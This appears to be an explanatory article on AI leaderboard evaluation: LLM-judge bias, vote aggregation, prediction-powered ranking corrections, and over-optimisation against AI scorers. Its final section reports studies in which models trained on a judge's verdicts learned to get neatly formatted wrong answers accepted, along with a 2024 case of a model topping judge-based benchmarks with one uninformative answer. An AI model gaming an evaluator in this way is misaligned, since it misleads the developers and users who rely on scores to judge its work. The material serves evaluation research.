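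Voters may disagree with an AI scorer because they missed something or because they want something different from an answer. One way to test this is to ask how they would vote if they had the scorer's information. For example, if voters preferred an answer whose links didn't support its claims, some would presumably change their vote after learning this. They wanted accurate sourcing, which is also the standard the scorer applies, but didn't notice it was missing. Others might keep their vote because the answer was clearer, or because they only wanted a quick idea and never intended to open the links. More information would not resolve their disagreement with the scorer.

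A platform could show people the checker's findings before they vote. Votes and AI scores would then probably agree more often, but the votes would no longer be an independent check on the AI scorer, and voters who trusted it too much would repeat its errors.

Creative work may have no correct answer to check against. In *Creativity Benchmark*, Bhat, Browne and Bingemann (2025) had 678 working marketing creatives compare ideas that language models had produced for 100 brands. They fitted a Bradley-Terry model to 11,012 comparisons, and the resulting ranking correlated weakly and inconsistently with those of three LLM judge setups.

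People barely separated the models, so noise could easily have scrambled the order. The best and worst differed by about 0.45 in θ, or 78 points on Arena's scale, which means the best model beat the worst only 61% of the time. The researchers also found biases specific to each AI judge. The judges may have had a different idea of creativity from people too, but their individual biases show that a shared standard doesn't fully explain the disagreement. All three causes are probably at work, and a rank correlation can't distinguish them.

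Repeated votes on the same items can show how much of a disagreement is noise. The rest is systematic, but no statistic can show whether it comes from bias or from the scorer and voters judging different things. If an AI scorer consistently marks long answers lower than voters do, it could be predicting votes badly or judging accuracy well, and the numbers would look the same in both cases. The platform has to decide what the scorer is for before deciding whether to correct it.

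### What a high correlation can hide

Suppose contestant A truly wins 60% of battles against B, and an AI scorer flips a quarter of the verdicts at random. A keeps three quarters of its wins and gains a quarter of its losses, so the scorer has it winning 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.25, or 55%. The lead has shrunk, but the order is still right. For any share f of verdicts flipped at random:

win rate by the AI scorer = 50% + (1 − 2f) × (true win rate − 50%)

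The leader therefore stays ahead on average as long as the scorer flips fewer than half of the verdicts, but the noise requires a larger sample. A's expected lead exceeds the usual 95% margin of error after about 92 battles at a win rate of 60%, and after about 380 at 55%.

Now suppose A truly wins 52% of battles, but a biased AI scorer wrongly changes 5 of every 100 verdicts from A to B. This scorer puts A's win rate at 47%, so B takes first place, even though 95% of the scorer's verdicts are correct. The noisy scorer gets only 75% of verdicts right, but because its errors are random, it would put A at 51% and keep A in first place.

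More battles make the bias harder to notice. After about 1,060 of them, B's false lead exceeds the margin of error and looks like a solid result. When contestants are close, a smaller bias can change their order. IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026) lists Meta's Muse Wonder at 1,511 points and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 1,507 in the Arena ranking for 9–15 November 2026. With a 4-point gap, Muse Wonder should win about 50.6% of direct comparisons, so a Claude judge that favoured its own developer by one percentage point would reverse the order.

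A correlation can also look good because the two signals agree about something that doesn't matter to the choice. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) tested how well an LLM judge picks the best of four answers to the same prompt. The study used 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts with answers from Llama models, and GPT-5 scored each answer from 0 to 100. The dataset also included a reference score for each answer. Landesberg didn't recompute these reference scores from votes, so the study is only indirect evidence about agreement with voters.

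Across all the answers, GPT-5's marks had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores. To see what this was worth in practice, Landesberg compared the average reference score of the judge's picks with that of random picks and of the best available ones:

recovery = (judge's picks − random picks) / (best picks − random picks)

The judge recovered 21.0% of the possible gain over a random pick. In an example from the paper, four answers have true scores of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68, so a random pick averages 0.74. A judge that recovers 21% of the possible gain would average about 0.78. GPT-5 found the best answer 31.6% of the time, compared with about 25% for guessing.

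The explanation lies in the differences between prompts. Some prompts get good answers from every model and others get poor ones, and such differences accounted for 74% of the variation in GPT-5's marks and 81% of the variation in the reference scores. The overall correlation combines agreement about prompts (r_between) with agreement about answers to the same prompt (r_within):

r = √(0.74 × 0.81) × r_between + √(0.26 × 0.19) × r_within

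Landesberg measured r_within at 0.27, so the last term is only about 0.06. The remaining 0.41 or so of the 0.47 came from agreement about which prompts had received good answers. That agreement doesn't help anyone choose among answers to the same prompt.

Ties made the problem worse. GPT-5 could give any mark from 0 to 100 but used only about 20, and it gave equal marks in 67% of the comparisons between answers to the same prompt. When Landesberg showed it two answers side by side, ties fell from 60% to 4% on a set of 7,000 pairs, and recovery rose from 21% to 61%. The set included 500 pairs with one deliberately bad answer, which raised the recovery figures. Still, GPT-5 could evidently detect differences that its marks didn't show. When it directly compared answers with equal marks but different reference scores, it nearly always chose a winner, and 78.5% of those choices were right. The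 improvement was less dependable when it had to choose among four answers with a limited number of comparisons.

Landesberg's warning applies to choosing single answers. According to the study, an overall correlation can still be good enough for comparing models across many prompts. Whether it is depends on whether the errors are spread evenly across the contestants, which neither the overall correlation nor r_within shows.

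### Arrow's theorem and the choice of weights

Even with unlimited votes and an unbiased fact-checker, X could lead on votes while Y led on facts. More data would not settle which should rank first, so the platform has to decide how much each signal counts, as Arena did when it gave facts a weight of 25%.

A famous result in the theory of voting seems to apply here. The economist Kenneth Arrow published it in 1951 for groups of people who each rank a list of options. If we treat the votes and the AI scorer as two voters, it concerns four conditions that a combined ranking might meet:

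- The method gives a complete ranking without cycles, however the two signals rank the contestants.
- If both signals put X above Y, so does the combined ranking.
- The order of X and Y depends only on how each signal orders those two, so a third contestant can't affect it.
- Neither signal gets its way in every disagreement.

With three or more contestants, no method can meet all four. The proof is short when there are only two signals. Suppose the votes rank X above Y, the facts rank Y above X, and the method ranks X above Y. Now suppose there is a third contestant, Z, and the votes rank the three X-Y-Z while the facts rank them Y-Z-X. The method must still rank X above Y, because Z can't affect their order, and it must rank Y above Z, because both signals do. It therefore ranks X above Z, which matches the votes and contradicts the facts on a second pair. Repeating this step with the contestants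 in other positions extends the result to every pair, so the votes alone determine the ranking. If the method ranks Y above X at the start, the facts alone determine it. Ranking X and Y equal doesn't help, because X would still end up above Z, and the same steps would then show that the votes determine the whole ranking.

Any method that works only from the two rank orders must therefore break one of the conditions. Averaging the ranks breaks the third:

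| Order by votes | Order by facts | Average rank of X | Average rank of Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, Y, Z | Y, Z, X | 2 | 1.5 |
| X, Z, Y | Y, X, Z | 1.5 | 2 |

In both rows, X ranks above Y on votes and below Y on facts. Only Z's position differs between the rows, yet Y leads in the first and X in the second.

Arena's composite method uses the size of the gaps as well as the order. Suppose again that X leads by 10 points on votes and Y leads by 40 on facts. With a 25% weight on facts, Y comes first. If Y's lead on facts were only 20 points, X would come first, even though each signal would still order X and Y the same way. The method therefore breaks Arrow's third condition. This seems reasonable here, because a large lead on facts should probably count for more than a small one.

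Using the gaps, however, requires someone to decide how many points on facts are worth one point on votes. The economist Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that replacing ranks with numerical scores doesn't avoid Arrow's result unless the scores of different voters are comparable. Votes and factuality have no natural common unit, so the platform has to create one. Arena does this partly through the constant T in its factuality formula, and the ranking therefore depends on T as well as the stated weight. If a different T halved every gap in the factuality ratings, Y's lead on facts would shrink from 40 points to 20, and X would come first with the weight still at 25%.

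Arrow's theorem doesn't determine the weight or make combining the signals pointless. It takes both rankings as given, so it can't show whether noise or bias has distorted them. Its conditions require X to rank above Y if X leads on both votes and facts. A weighted average of their ratings does this at any weight, so the choice of weight matters only for pairs that the signals order differently.

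## How can votes correct a biased AI scorer?

Prediction-powered inference uses a fairly small number of votes to correct an AI scorer that is meant to predict them. It takes many AI judgements, measures their bias on the items that people have also judged, and subtracts that bias from the total. The method dates from 2023, and *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023) added a way to choose how heavily to rely on the AI.

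### One pair of models

Suppose a platform wants to know how often voters would prefer model A to model B. An AI scorer has compared their answers to 10,000 prompts that nobody has voted on, and it picked A for 62% of them. For another 400 prompts, there is both an AI verdict and a vote. On these the scorer picked A 60% of the time and voters picked A 54% of the time, so the scorer seems to overstate A's win rate by 6 points. Subtracting this from the result on the large set gives the corrected estimate:

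62% − (60% − 54%) = 56%

The same sum can be written starting from the votes, as 54% + (62% − 60%) = 56%. The scorer's figure for A was slightly lower on the 400 prompts (60%) than on the 10,000 (62%), which suggests that the 400 were a little unfavourable to A, so the estimate moves up from 54%. The scorer's bias is in both figures, so subtracting one from the other cancels it.

The scorer's bias cancels only if the 400 prompts are drawn at random from the same kind of prompts as the 10,000. Suppose the scorer overstates A's win rate by 2 points in casual conversation and by 10 points in coding. If all the votes come from conversations, but the unvoted prompts are half conversation and half coding, the platform will subtract 2 points when it should subtract 6.

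Adding the AI scores makes the estimate more precise. The votes alone give 54% with a 95% margin of error of ±4.9 points, so B could still be the better model. The scorer alone gives 62% ± 1.0, which is precise but well above the votes' figure. The corrected estimate is 56% ± 4.4, which is enough to put A ahead.

These margins depend on how often the scorer and the voters agree on individual prompts. If they agree on 80% of the 400, the results must be:

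| | Voter prefers A | Voter prefers B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scorer prefers A | 188 | 52 | 240 |
| Scorer prefers B | 28 | 132 | 160 |
| Total | 216 | 184 | 400 |

A single vote has a variance of 0.54 × 0.46, or 0.2484, so the average of 400 votes has a variance of 0.000621. The corrected estimate has two sources of error:

- The scorer's average on the 10,000 prompts has a variance of 0.62 × 0.38 / 10,000, or about 0.000024.
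- The estimate of the bias has a variance of 0.000491. The scorer's verdict minus the vote is +1 on 52 prompts, −1 on 28 and 0 on the rest, which gives a variance of 0.20 − 0.06², or 0.1964, to divide by 400.

These add up to about 0.000515. A platform relying on votes alone would need 0.2484 / 0.000515, or about 480 votes, to be equally precise. The 10,000 AI judgements therefore add the equivalent of only about 80 votes.

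### How far to rely on the scorer

A less accurate scorer can make the estimate worse than no scorer at all. If the agreement in the example were 70%, with the same totals, the bias would be so hard to estimate that the 400 votes would be worth only about 325. To prevent this, PPI++ multiplies the scorer's contribution by a weight, λ (unrelated to the penalty in Arena's composite loss):

estimate = 54% + λ × (62% − 60%)

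Setting λ to 1 gives the full correction from before, and setting it to 0 ignores the scorer. The choice of λ affects only the estimate's precision. It doesn't bring the bias back, because the scorer's expected average is the same on both sets of prompts, however biased the scorer is.

The best weight depends on how much a vote tends to change when the AI verdict does. When the scorer picked A, 78.3% of voters did too (188 of 240). When it picked B, 17.5% of voters still picked A (28 of 160). A vote for A is therefore about 61 points more likely when the scorer picks A than when it picks B. So if the scorer's win rate for A is 2 points higher on the large set, we should expect the voters' win rate to be only about 1.2 points higher. The full correction adds 2 points, which is too much.

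The exact formula lowers the weight slightly more, because the 62% has some sampling error of its own:

λ = Cov(score, vote) / (variance of the 400 scores + 400/10,000 × variance of the 10,000 scores)

λ = 0.146 / (0.24 + 0.04 × 0.2356) ≈ 0.59

The covariance, 0.146, is the share of prompts on which both picked A (188 of 400, or 0.47) minus the share expected if the verdicts were unrelated (0.60 × 0.54). With this weight, the variance falls to:

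(0.2484 − 0.146² / 0.2494) / 400 ≈ 0.000407

This makes the 400 votes as informative as about 610 votes alone. The estimate becomes 55.2% ± 4.0, close to the earlier 56% but more precise. At 70% agreement, the best weight would be about 0.38, and the 400 votes would be as informative as 470 instead of 325.

### A ceiling on the savings

More AI judgements would barely help in this example. Even with an unlimited number, the 400 votes would be worth no more than about 620, because most of the remaining uncertainty is about the scorer's bias, and only votes can reduce it. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, give the general ceiling:

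largest possible gain = 1 / (1 − ρ²)

Here ρ is the correlation between scores and human judgements on individual items. In the example it is 0.60, so the scores can make votes worth at most 1.56 times as much. For binary scores, there is a proof that no other unbiased method that treats the scorer as a black box can beat the best-weighted one.

Their best-known result, given in the subtitle "LLM as Judge won't beat twice the data", applies this to a scorer that judges a model at least as good as itself. If the scorer agrees with the true labels at least half the time, but no more often than the model succeeds at its task, ρ² is at most 0.5. However many AI judgements the platform adds, they can then at most double the effective number of human labels.

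The limit can seem strict for an accurate scorer. Suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly, and a scorer rejects every wrong answer but also an equal number of right ones. The scorer is correct 90% of the time, but half of its rejections are mistakes, and approving every answer would be just as accurate. Here ρ² is 0.44, and each human label is worth 1.8.

The condition for this bound fails in the example of A and B, since the scorer agrees with voters 80% of the time and A wins only 54% of the votes. It also fails in most comparisons between close rivals, because each model wins about half the votes and any useful scorer agrees with voters more than half the time. The general ceiling still applies. If voters and the scorer each split evenly between the two models, the scorer must agree with voters about 85% of the time to make votes worth double.

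Disagreement among voters may make this impossible. If ties are ignored, the 33.2% conflict rate on the hard pairs in Feng and colleagues' study means that about two thirds of the variance in votes on evenly matched models comes from who happens to vote. Even a scorer that predicted the exact share of voters preferring each answer could make those votes worth only 1.5 times as much. On the easy pairs, the limit would be about 3.4.

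Dorner and colleagues also tested the ceiling on real data. On MT-Bench, which compares chatbot answers, GPT-4's verdicts nearly doubled the value of expert judgements for some models but never fully doubled it. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test, the gain was often much smaller, and with binary scores it exceeded a factor of two only when leading models judged the far weaker Llama 2 7B. Letting the judge give probabilities instead of firm verdicts helped somewhat. The models are now old, but the ceiling is a mathematical result and applies to newer ones too.

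A high match rate doesn't guarantee that a scorer will greatly reduce the number of votes needed. If a model wins 90% of its battles and a scorer declares it the winner in a random 90% of them, the scorer's verdicts match the results in 82% of battles. The scorer is unbiased, but its verdicts contain no information about which battles the model won. The platform can't use the lack of bias to reduce the number of votes, because confirming that the bias is zero would take as many votes as measuring the win rate directly.

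The bound allows larger savings where judging is much easier than doing the task, or where there is plenty of data for training a specialised evaluator. Arena's reward model may be an example of the second case, since it was trained on millions of votes. Even a doubling wouldn't settle the order at the top of Arena's November ranking, because the margin of error on the leader's 7-point lead would only fall from about 11 points to 8.

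### From one pair to a whole ranking

Chatzi, Straitouri and colleagues (2024), in *Prediction-Powered Ranking of Large Language Models*, extended the method from one win rate to a ranking. They estimate how often people would prefer each model to a randomly chosen opponent. To do this, they take the scorer's win rates from a large set of comparisons and correct them with a small set that people have also judged.

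The errors in these win rates are related, because a lucky win raises one model's win rate and lowers its opponent's. Chatzi and colleagues therefore calculate a joint confidence region, which contains all the models' true win rates with a chosen probability, such as 95%. They count one model as better than another only if it has the higher win rate everywhere in the region.

Each model then gets a set of possible ranks. If two of ten models are clearly better than it and five are clearly worse, it could be third, fourth or fifth. With enough data, the chance that every model's true rank falls within its set is at least 95%. This holds however badly the scorer agrees with people, because poor agreement only widens the sets. In tests with votes from Chatbot Arena, rank sets based only on the verdicts of GPT-3.5, Claude 3 or GPT-4 were often inconsistent with the human ranking.

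The method needs human votes on every model and assumes that pairs of models are chosen uniformly at random. Live platforms have good reasons to choose pairs differently. They may show new models more often to rank them sooner, or concentrate on pairs of close rivals because another vote is most informative there.

### Correcting for uneven sampling

In *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*, Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026) present PP-Rank, which they designed for platforms that use earlier votes to choose which pair of models to compare next. As an example of how much uncertainty votes can leave, they cite Arena's mathematics ranking in October 2026, where the top model's possible ranks ran from 1 to 29.

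Uneven sampling can change a ranking even when voters' preferences stay the same. Suppose three models have these win rates:

| Battle | Winner's share of votes |
|---|---|
| A against B | A, 55% |
| A against C | A, 60% |
| B against C | B, 80% |

If the platform shows each pair equally often, B comes first in a Bradley-Terry ranking, because it wins 62.5% of its battles on average and A wins 57.5%. But if 90% of battles are between A and B, the fit mostly reflects A's narrow win over B, and A comes first. More votes wouldn't change this. One rating per model can't reproduce all three win rates, so the fit gives the most weight to the pairs with the most battles.

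PP-Rank avoids this by finding the ratings that solve the following equation:

(1/N) Σᵢ Σₐ λₐ · g(a, fₐ(x̃ᵢ)) + (1/n) Σₜ (1/πₜ) · [g(aₜ, yₜ) − λₐₜ · g(aₜ, fₐₜ(xₜ))] = 0

- **g** measures how far a result differs from what the ratings predict. For a vote y on models j and k, it is y minus the Bradley-Terry probability that j wins, counted in favour of j and against k. When the ratings are right, these differences balance out for every model.
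- **The first sum** covers N prompts without votes, x̃ᵢ. For each prompt and every pair of models a, the scorer predicts the vote, fₐ(x̃ᵢ). This plays the part of the 62% in the earlier example.
- **The square brackets** contain the correction. For each of the n battles with a vote, they compare the actual vote yₜ with the scorer's prediction for the same battle, as the 54% and the 60% did before.
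- **λₐ** is the weight on the scorer, which can be different for each pair. The scorer may predict votes well for some models and badly for others.
- **πₜ** is the probability that the platform would choose this pair at that moment. Dividing by it means that a battle from a pair with a 90% chance counts one eighteenth as much as a battle from a pair with a 5% chance.

With a single pair of models, πₜ is 1. If g is the vote minus the win rate, the equation becomes the earlier weighted formula, 54% + λ × (62% − 60%).

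To test this, Sargent and colleagues simulated votes on ten models under several ways of choosing pairs, and calculated 90% confidence intervals for the rating gap between every two models. The table shows how often the interval contained the true gap, for the pair of models where each method did worst:

| How the platform chooses pairs | Votes only, unadjusted | PPI++ | Votes only, reweighted | PP-Rank |
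|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly among the current top five | 40% | 0% | 88% | 88% |
| Favouring the top 30%, similar to Arena's 2025 rule | 72% | 17% | 88% | 88% |

PPI++ presumably does so badly because the battles with votes no longer resemble those without, so the scorer's bias doesn't cancel. Reweighting fixes this but makes the ratings somewhat less precise, because votes on a rarely shown pair count many times over and a few unusual ones can move the ratings a lot. Using the scorer reduces this effect, since PP-Rank multiplies only the difference between the vote and the weighted prediction.

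### What PP-Rank guarantees and saves

PP-Rank chooses the weights that minimise the total variance of the estimated ratings. Since it could set every weight to zero and use only the votes, adding the scorer cannot make the total variance higher than it would be with the reweighted votes alone. This guarantee is asymptotic, and with few votes the estimated weights could be poor. It also covers only the sum of the variances, so one model's rating could become less precise while the others improve.

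In the main simulation, with 10,000 votes and another 30,000 prompts judged only by AI, PP-Rank reduced the mean squared error of the ratings by 35.6%. That makes each vote as informative as about 1.55 votes without AI scores, similar to the example of A and B. In a separate test, when the platform focused on the models still in contention, votes alone identified the best model with statistical confidence in 52% of trials, and PP-Rank did so in 74%.

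The gains may be smaller with real voters. The prompts and answers were real, but the "votes" came from a reward model, which picked the answer it scored higher, or a tie if the scores were close. Unlike people, who often disagree, the model would always vote the same way on the same two answers. An AI scorer may also predict another AI model's votes more easily than a crowd's.

PP-Rank can also use the added precision to save money. Some models cost far more to run than others, and a platform might prefer to show them less often. In a fully synthetic test, Sargent and colleagues gave four models prices between $0.07 and $40 per million tokens. The platform normally showed the two cheapest, and chose pairs at random only as often as it needed to match the precision of votes alone. The savings depended heavily on the scorer:

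| Correlation between the scorer's predictions and the true vote probabilities | Reduction in cost |
|---|---|
| 1.00 | 52.6% |
| 0.95 | 40.7% |
| 0.71 | 14.3% |
| 0.32 | 2.0% |
| 0 | 0.2% |

The largest reported saving, 53%, therefore requires a scorer that gives the exact probability of every vote. The saving also depends on prices, because showing a model less often saves little if it costs about the same as the others.

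Random sampling can't fall to zero unless the scorer predicts every individual vote exactly. Sargent and colleagues prove that if voters are at all unpredictable and the chance of showing a pair shrinks towards zero, no well-behaved estimate of that pair's win rate can improve at the usual pace, where 100 times as many votes make the error 10 times smaller. Suppose the chance of showing a pair is one over the square root of the number of battles so far. The pair has about 200 votes after 10,000 battles and about 2,000 after a million. The platform has collected 100 times as many votes overall, but the error for this pair is only about 3 times smaller.

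The proof shows that if a platform uses AI scores to avoid showing a pair to people, it can't expect its estimate for that pair to improve as quickly as its estimates for other pairs. The proof doesn't rule out learning the pair's win rate eventually.

PP-Rank also assumes that the scorer wasn't trained on the votes used to correct it. A reward model may predict the votes in its training set better than new ones, so measuring its bias with those same votes would make it look too accurate. Arena trains its reward model on its own votes, so it would have to hold some back for the correction. Sargent and colleagues leave scorers trained on incoming votes to future work, along with changes in voters' tastes.

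### Before the votes arrive

None of these corrections is available for a model that nobody has voted on. AutoEval ranks such models using votes from a reward model, and Arena's published steps include no correction for the new model until human votes arrive. The reward model learned from votes on older models, which should remove biases that apply to all models. But if it overrates a trait specific to the new model, the provisional rating will be too high.

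You can't detect a scorer's bias by collecting more AI verdicts. Suppose a scorer gives long answers a bonus worth 50 rating points. It will make the same choices as an unbiased scorer if the long answers really were 50 points better. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* that when every answer has its own unknown quality, the judge's comparisons can't distinguish the two cases. They checked this on 48 sets of verdicts from real LLM judges, and increasing the number of comparisons 26-fold made no difference.

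A common remedy is to estimate the effect of length statistically and remove it. According to Xu and colleagues, this works only by assuming that longer answers are no better on average. That assumption improved results on the LLMBar benchmark but worsened them on SummEval and Nectar, where longer answers presumably did tend to be better. They suggest checking the assumption against a small set of trusted human labels. Another method requires no human labels. The judge compares short and elaborate versions of the same content, which shows how much it favors elaboration, but this only works for biases that someone has thought to test.

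Votes on older models can also help. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Anchored Inference for Ranking New Models with Large Language Model Judges*, propose a method called ANCHOR for the situation AutoEval is in. They assume that a scorer compares a new model with an older one as follows:

P(scorer prefers new to old) = 1 / (1 + e^−(c(θ_new − θ_old) + b_new − b_old))

The ratings θ are the ones voters would give. The factor c measures how much the scorer stretches or shrinks the gaps between models, and b is the bonus it gives an answer for features such as length and formatting. ANCHOR estimates the older models' ratings from votes, then estimates c and b by comparing those ratings with the scorer's past verdicts. That leaves only the new model's rating, θ_new, to estimate. In the earlier AutoEval example, the reward model put a new model 164 points ahead of an opponent when people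 would have put it 100 ahead. If past comparisons showed that the reward model stretched every gap by a factor of 1.64, ANCHOR would divide 164 by 1.64 and recover the 100-point gap.

This relies on the scorer treating the new model as it treated the old ones. If a scorer favours its own developer's models in a way that length, formatting and the other measured features don't capture, ANCHOR will count the favouritism as quality. The new model's answers also have to resemble older ones closely enough for past verdicts to be useful.

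Zhou and colleagues also find that only votes can determine the scale of the human ratings, because the scorer's verdicts would be the same if those ratings were all twice as far apart and c were half as large. On data from Chatbot Arena, ANCHOR estimated ratings more accurately than the methods they compared it with, but extra AI verdicts can't remove the uncertainty from having few human votes.

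Once people vote on the new model, the reward model can score the same pairs of answers, so each vote creates a doubly judged item. Arena could then measure the reward model's bias in scoring the new model. In its description of AutoEval, Arena says that human votes update the score, but not whether it then drops the AI votes or keeps counting them.

### Votes as the truth

Prediction-powered inference treats the votes as correct. In the example, the scorer picked A on 240 of the 400 prompts and voters picked A on 216. Suppose this difference of 24 arose because B made confident false claims that the scorer caught and voters missed. The full correction would still subtract 6 percentage points from A's win rate, as it would if the scorer had been wrong. More votes would shrink the margin of error, but the result would still reward B for misleading people. The method would also treat votes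 cast to manipulate the ranking as correct.

Dorner and colleagues note that their results also apply when the cheap, biased judgements come from crowdworkers and the trusted labels come from experts. A platform more interested in accuracy than popularity could therefore have experts check the 400 prompts and use their verdicts to correct both the scorer and the votes, though the ranking would then reproduce the experts' mistakes instead of the voters'.

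## What happens when contestants optimise for the AI scorer?

In 2024, researchers showed that a model could top automatic benchmarks that used LLM judges by giving the same uninformative answer to every prompt. Few voters would have preferred that answer to a real one, so even a small number of votes would have exposed it. Newer studies describe errors that are harder to catch because they look like ordinary answers. A model can learn these errors without anyone designing them when its developer trains it on an AI scorer's verdicts, a common way to improve models without paying for human labels.

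Such training can lead to over-optimisation, where raising a score no longer improves the quality it is meant to measure, or even reduces it. Two studies from 2026 looked for this using school maths questions. These have an answer key, which shows whether a higher score came from better answers.

### Errors that become more convincing

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, used the same language model as contestant and judge. Each round of training had three steps:

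1. The model wrote four answers to each of 128 questions.
2. It judged every answer without a reference answer to compare it with, accepting some and rejecting others.
3. The training algorithm paired accepted answers with rejected answers to the same question, and made the model more likely to write the accepted ones.

After two rounds, Zhou tested the model on 1,319 new questions, using an answer key that neither the contestant nor the judge had seen. These are the results for Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with three training runs averaged:

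| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Answers the judge accepted | 71.6% | 93.8% |
| Answers that were correct | 20.9% | 20.2% |

Before training, the share of answers the judge accepted was already 51 percentage points higher than the share that were correct. Training widened this gap by another 23 points, to about 74.

The judge also lost nearly all its value as a filter. It accepted about 96% of correct answers both before and after training, but its acceptance of wrong answers rose from 65% to 91% in the most conservative of the three runs. An accepted answer was therefore correct about 28% of the time before training, when 21% of all answers were correct, and about 21% of the time afterwards, when 20% were. The wrong answers it accepted after training were neatly laid out and shorter on average than before, with mistakes in the arithmetic.

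When Zhou rewarded answers that matched the key instead of answers the judge accepted, accuracy rose by 3 points and the gap between acceptance and accuracy hardly moved. The inflation therefore came from the judge's verdicts rather than from the training algorithm alone. With Gemma-3-12B as both contestant and judge, though, three of five runs showed clear inflation and two showed none.

### How much room there is for error

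The judge can overrate a contestant only by accepting its wrong answers. If a is the contestant's accuracy, the gap between the acceptance rate and the accuracy is:

gap = (1 − a) × (share of wrong answers accepted) − a × (share of correct answers rejected)

The gap can't exceed 1 − a, which it would reach if the judge accepted everything. A contestant that is right 90% of the time can gain at most 10 points this way, while one that is right 20% of the time can gain 80. Zhou compared this limit with the gap after training in several settings:

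| Setting | Accuracy before training | Largest possible gap | Gap after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths without reasoning, 4B model | 20.9% | 79.1 points | 73.5 points |
| Maths without reasoning, 8B model | 32.0% | 68.0 points | 62.0 points |
| Maths with step-by-step reasoning, 4B model | 83.6% | 16.4 points | 8.6 points |
| Factual questions (TruthfulQA), 4B model | 89.3% | 10.7 points | −4.1 points |

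The large gaps arose because Zhou switched off the contestant's reasoning to keep its accuracy low, which a developer trying to win would not do. But a strong model also gets many answers wrong if the questions are hard enough. A 1.7B model that could reason freely answered about 30% of recent programming problems correctly, and its own verdicts overstated that accuracy by 27.5 points before any training.

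The ceiling also makes AI judges least trustworthy on questions near the limit of what contestants can do. Platforms would most like to use these questions, because easy ones no longer separate the leading models.

### Solving the problem before judging the answer

Telling the judge to work out the answer itself and reject anything doubtful reduced its acceptance of wrong answers only from 89% to 72%, on a smaller test of 128 questions. Acceptance fell to 1.2% when Zhou then required the judge to write down its own final answer before comparing it with the contestant's, which remained visible throughout.

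The explanation is that a judge working independently accepts a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake:

share of wrong answers accepted ≤ 1 − (judge's own accuracy)

Qwen3-4B solved 93% of the problems on its own, so as a judge it should have accepted at most 7% of wrong answers. Under the first instruction it accepted 72%, about ten times as many, so the contestant's answer must have influenced the judge's supposedly independent solution.

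Hiding the contestant's answer until the judge had finished worked equally well. When this method was used as a training reward, the judge accepted none of roughly 380 wrong answers across three runs. The new reward prevented the inflation, but the contestant's accuracy at maths stayed about the same.

The result is less surprising given how much better the judge was than the contestant. The judge solved 93% of the problems, which made it almost an answer key, while the same model without reasoning solved only 21%. In the programming test, Zhou had judges pick from 16 attempts at each problem. Solving the problem first reduced the 8B judge's overestimate from 38 points to 23. For the 1.7B judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong, the overestimate grew from 59 points to 64.

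The method also needs a final answer that the judge can match exactly, which many Arena prompts, such as a request for a cover letter, don't have. Zhou suggests that a judge could commit to its criteria in advance instead, but leaves this to future work. Feng and colleagues found that writing the criteria first made judges more consistent, but their contestants hadn't trained to satisfy those judges.

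### Does a better judge help?

If the judge's lead over the contestant matters more than the judge's own ability, a platform needs a better judge with every new generation of models. Otherwise, a good judge should stay useful for longer. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, tried to determine which matters more by training two small models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, against eight judges in 12 combinations.

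The questions came from the same maths test. Each judge was given a problem and a solution and assessed whether the final answer was correct. Its confidence in "yes" became the reward. Each training step used 64 answers. The judges never changed, so the contestant could search for their weaknesses.

Some judges accept many wrong answers from the start, so Wang measured how much of the remaining room for error the contestant had used up:

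h = (F − F₀) / (1 − F₀)

F₀ is the share of wrong answers the judge accepts before training, and F is the share it accepts later. The best judge, Qwen2.5-7B, accepted 16% of the smaller contestant's wrong answers at first and 47% later, which gives an h of about 0.37. If it had later accepted all of them, h would be 1.

To measure the judges' ability, Wang used the probability that a judge scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one, known as the AUC. A judge that guesses has an AUC of 0.5. The table shows the results for the smaller contestant, whose accuracy was 33% at the start:

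| Judge | AUC before training | Steps until h reached 0.3 | h in steps 101–150 | Contestant's accuracy at step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.740 | 14 | 0.98 | 9% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.759 | 13 | 0.99 | 2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.762 | 19 | 0.83 | 11% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.829 | 17 | 0.85 | 21% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.842 | 23 | 0.67 | 30% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.844 | 17 | 0.82 | 25% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.885 | 49 | 0.37 | 33% |

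Judges with a higher AUC tended to hold up better. Across all 12 combinations, the correlation between AUC and the final h was −0.69, although the 95% interval is wide, from −0.94 to −0.14. Within each family, the larger judge also did better than the smaller one. But size is a poor guide across families, since the three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters ended with h values of 0.37, 0.67 and 0.85.

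Even the best judge accepted about half of the wrong answers by the end. One of these answers was correct in every step except the last, which gave the sum of 5, 8 and 28 as 31 instead of 41.

None of the 12 combinations raised average accuracy on new questions by more than 4 points at any stage, and accuracy collapsed with weak judges. For comparison, Wang also trained both contestants with the answer key as the reward. The larger one gained 5.4 points, so the judges' verdicts were a less effective reward than the key. The smaller one gained only 2.2 points, which could be chance, so its failure to improve can't be attributed to the judges. However, its collapse can be attributed to the weak judges, because its accuracy held up with the answer key, ending at 32%.

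A developer watching the training could easily have missed all this. With Qwen2.5-3B as judge, the accuracy of the smaller contestant's training answers rose from 24% to 39%. A model samples its answers with some randomness during training, and Wang found that the samples had mostly concentrated on the answers the model already considered most likely. When it always gave its most likely answer, it was no more accurate than before.

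### The judge's ability or its lead

Wang defined the judge's lead over a contestant with accuracy a as:

lead = ln(AUC / (1 − AUC)) − ln(a / (1 − a))

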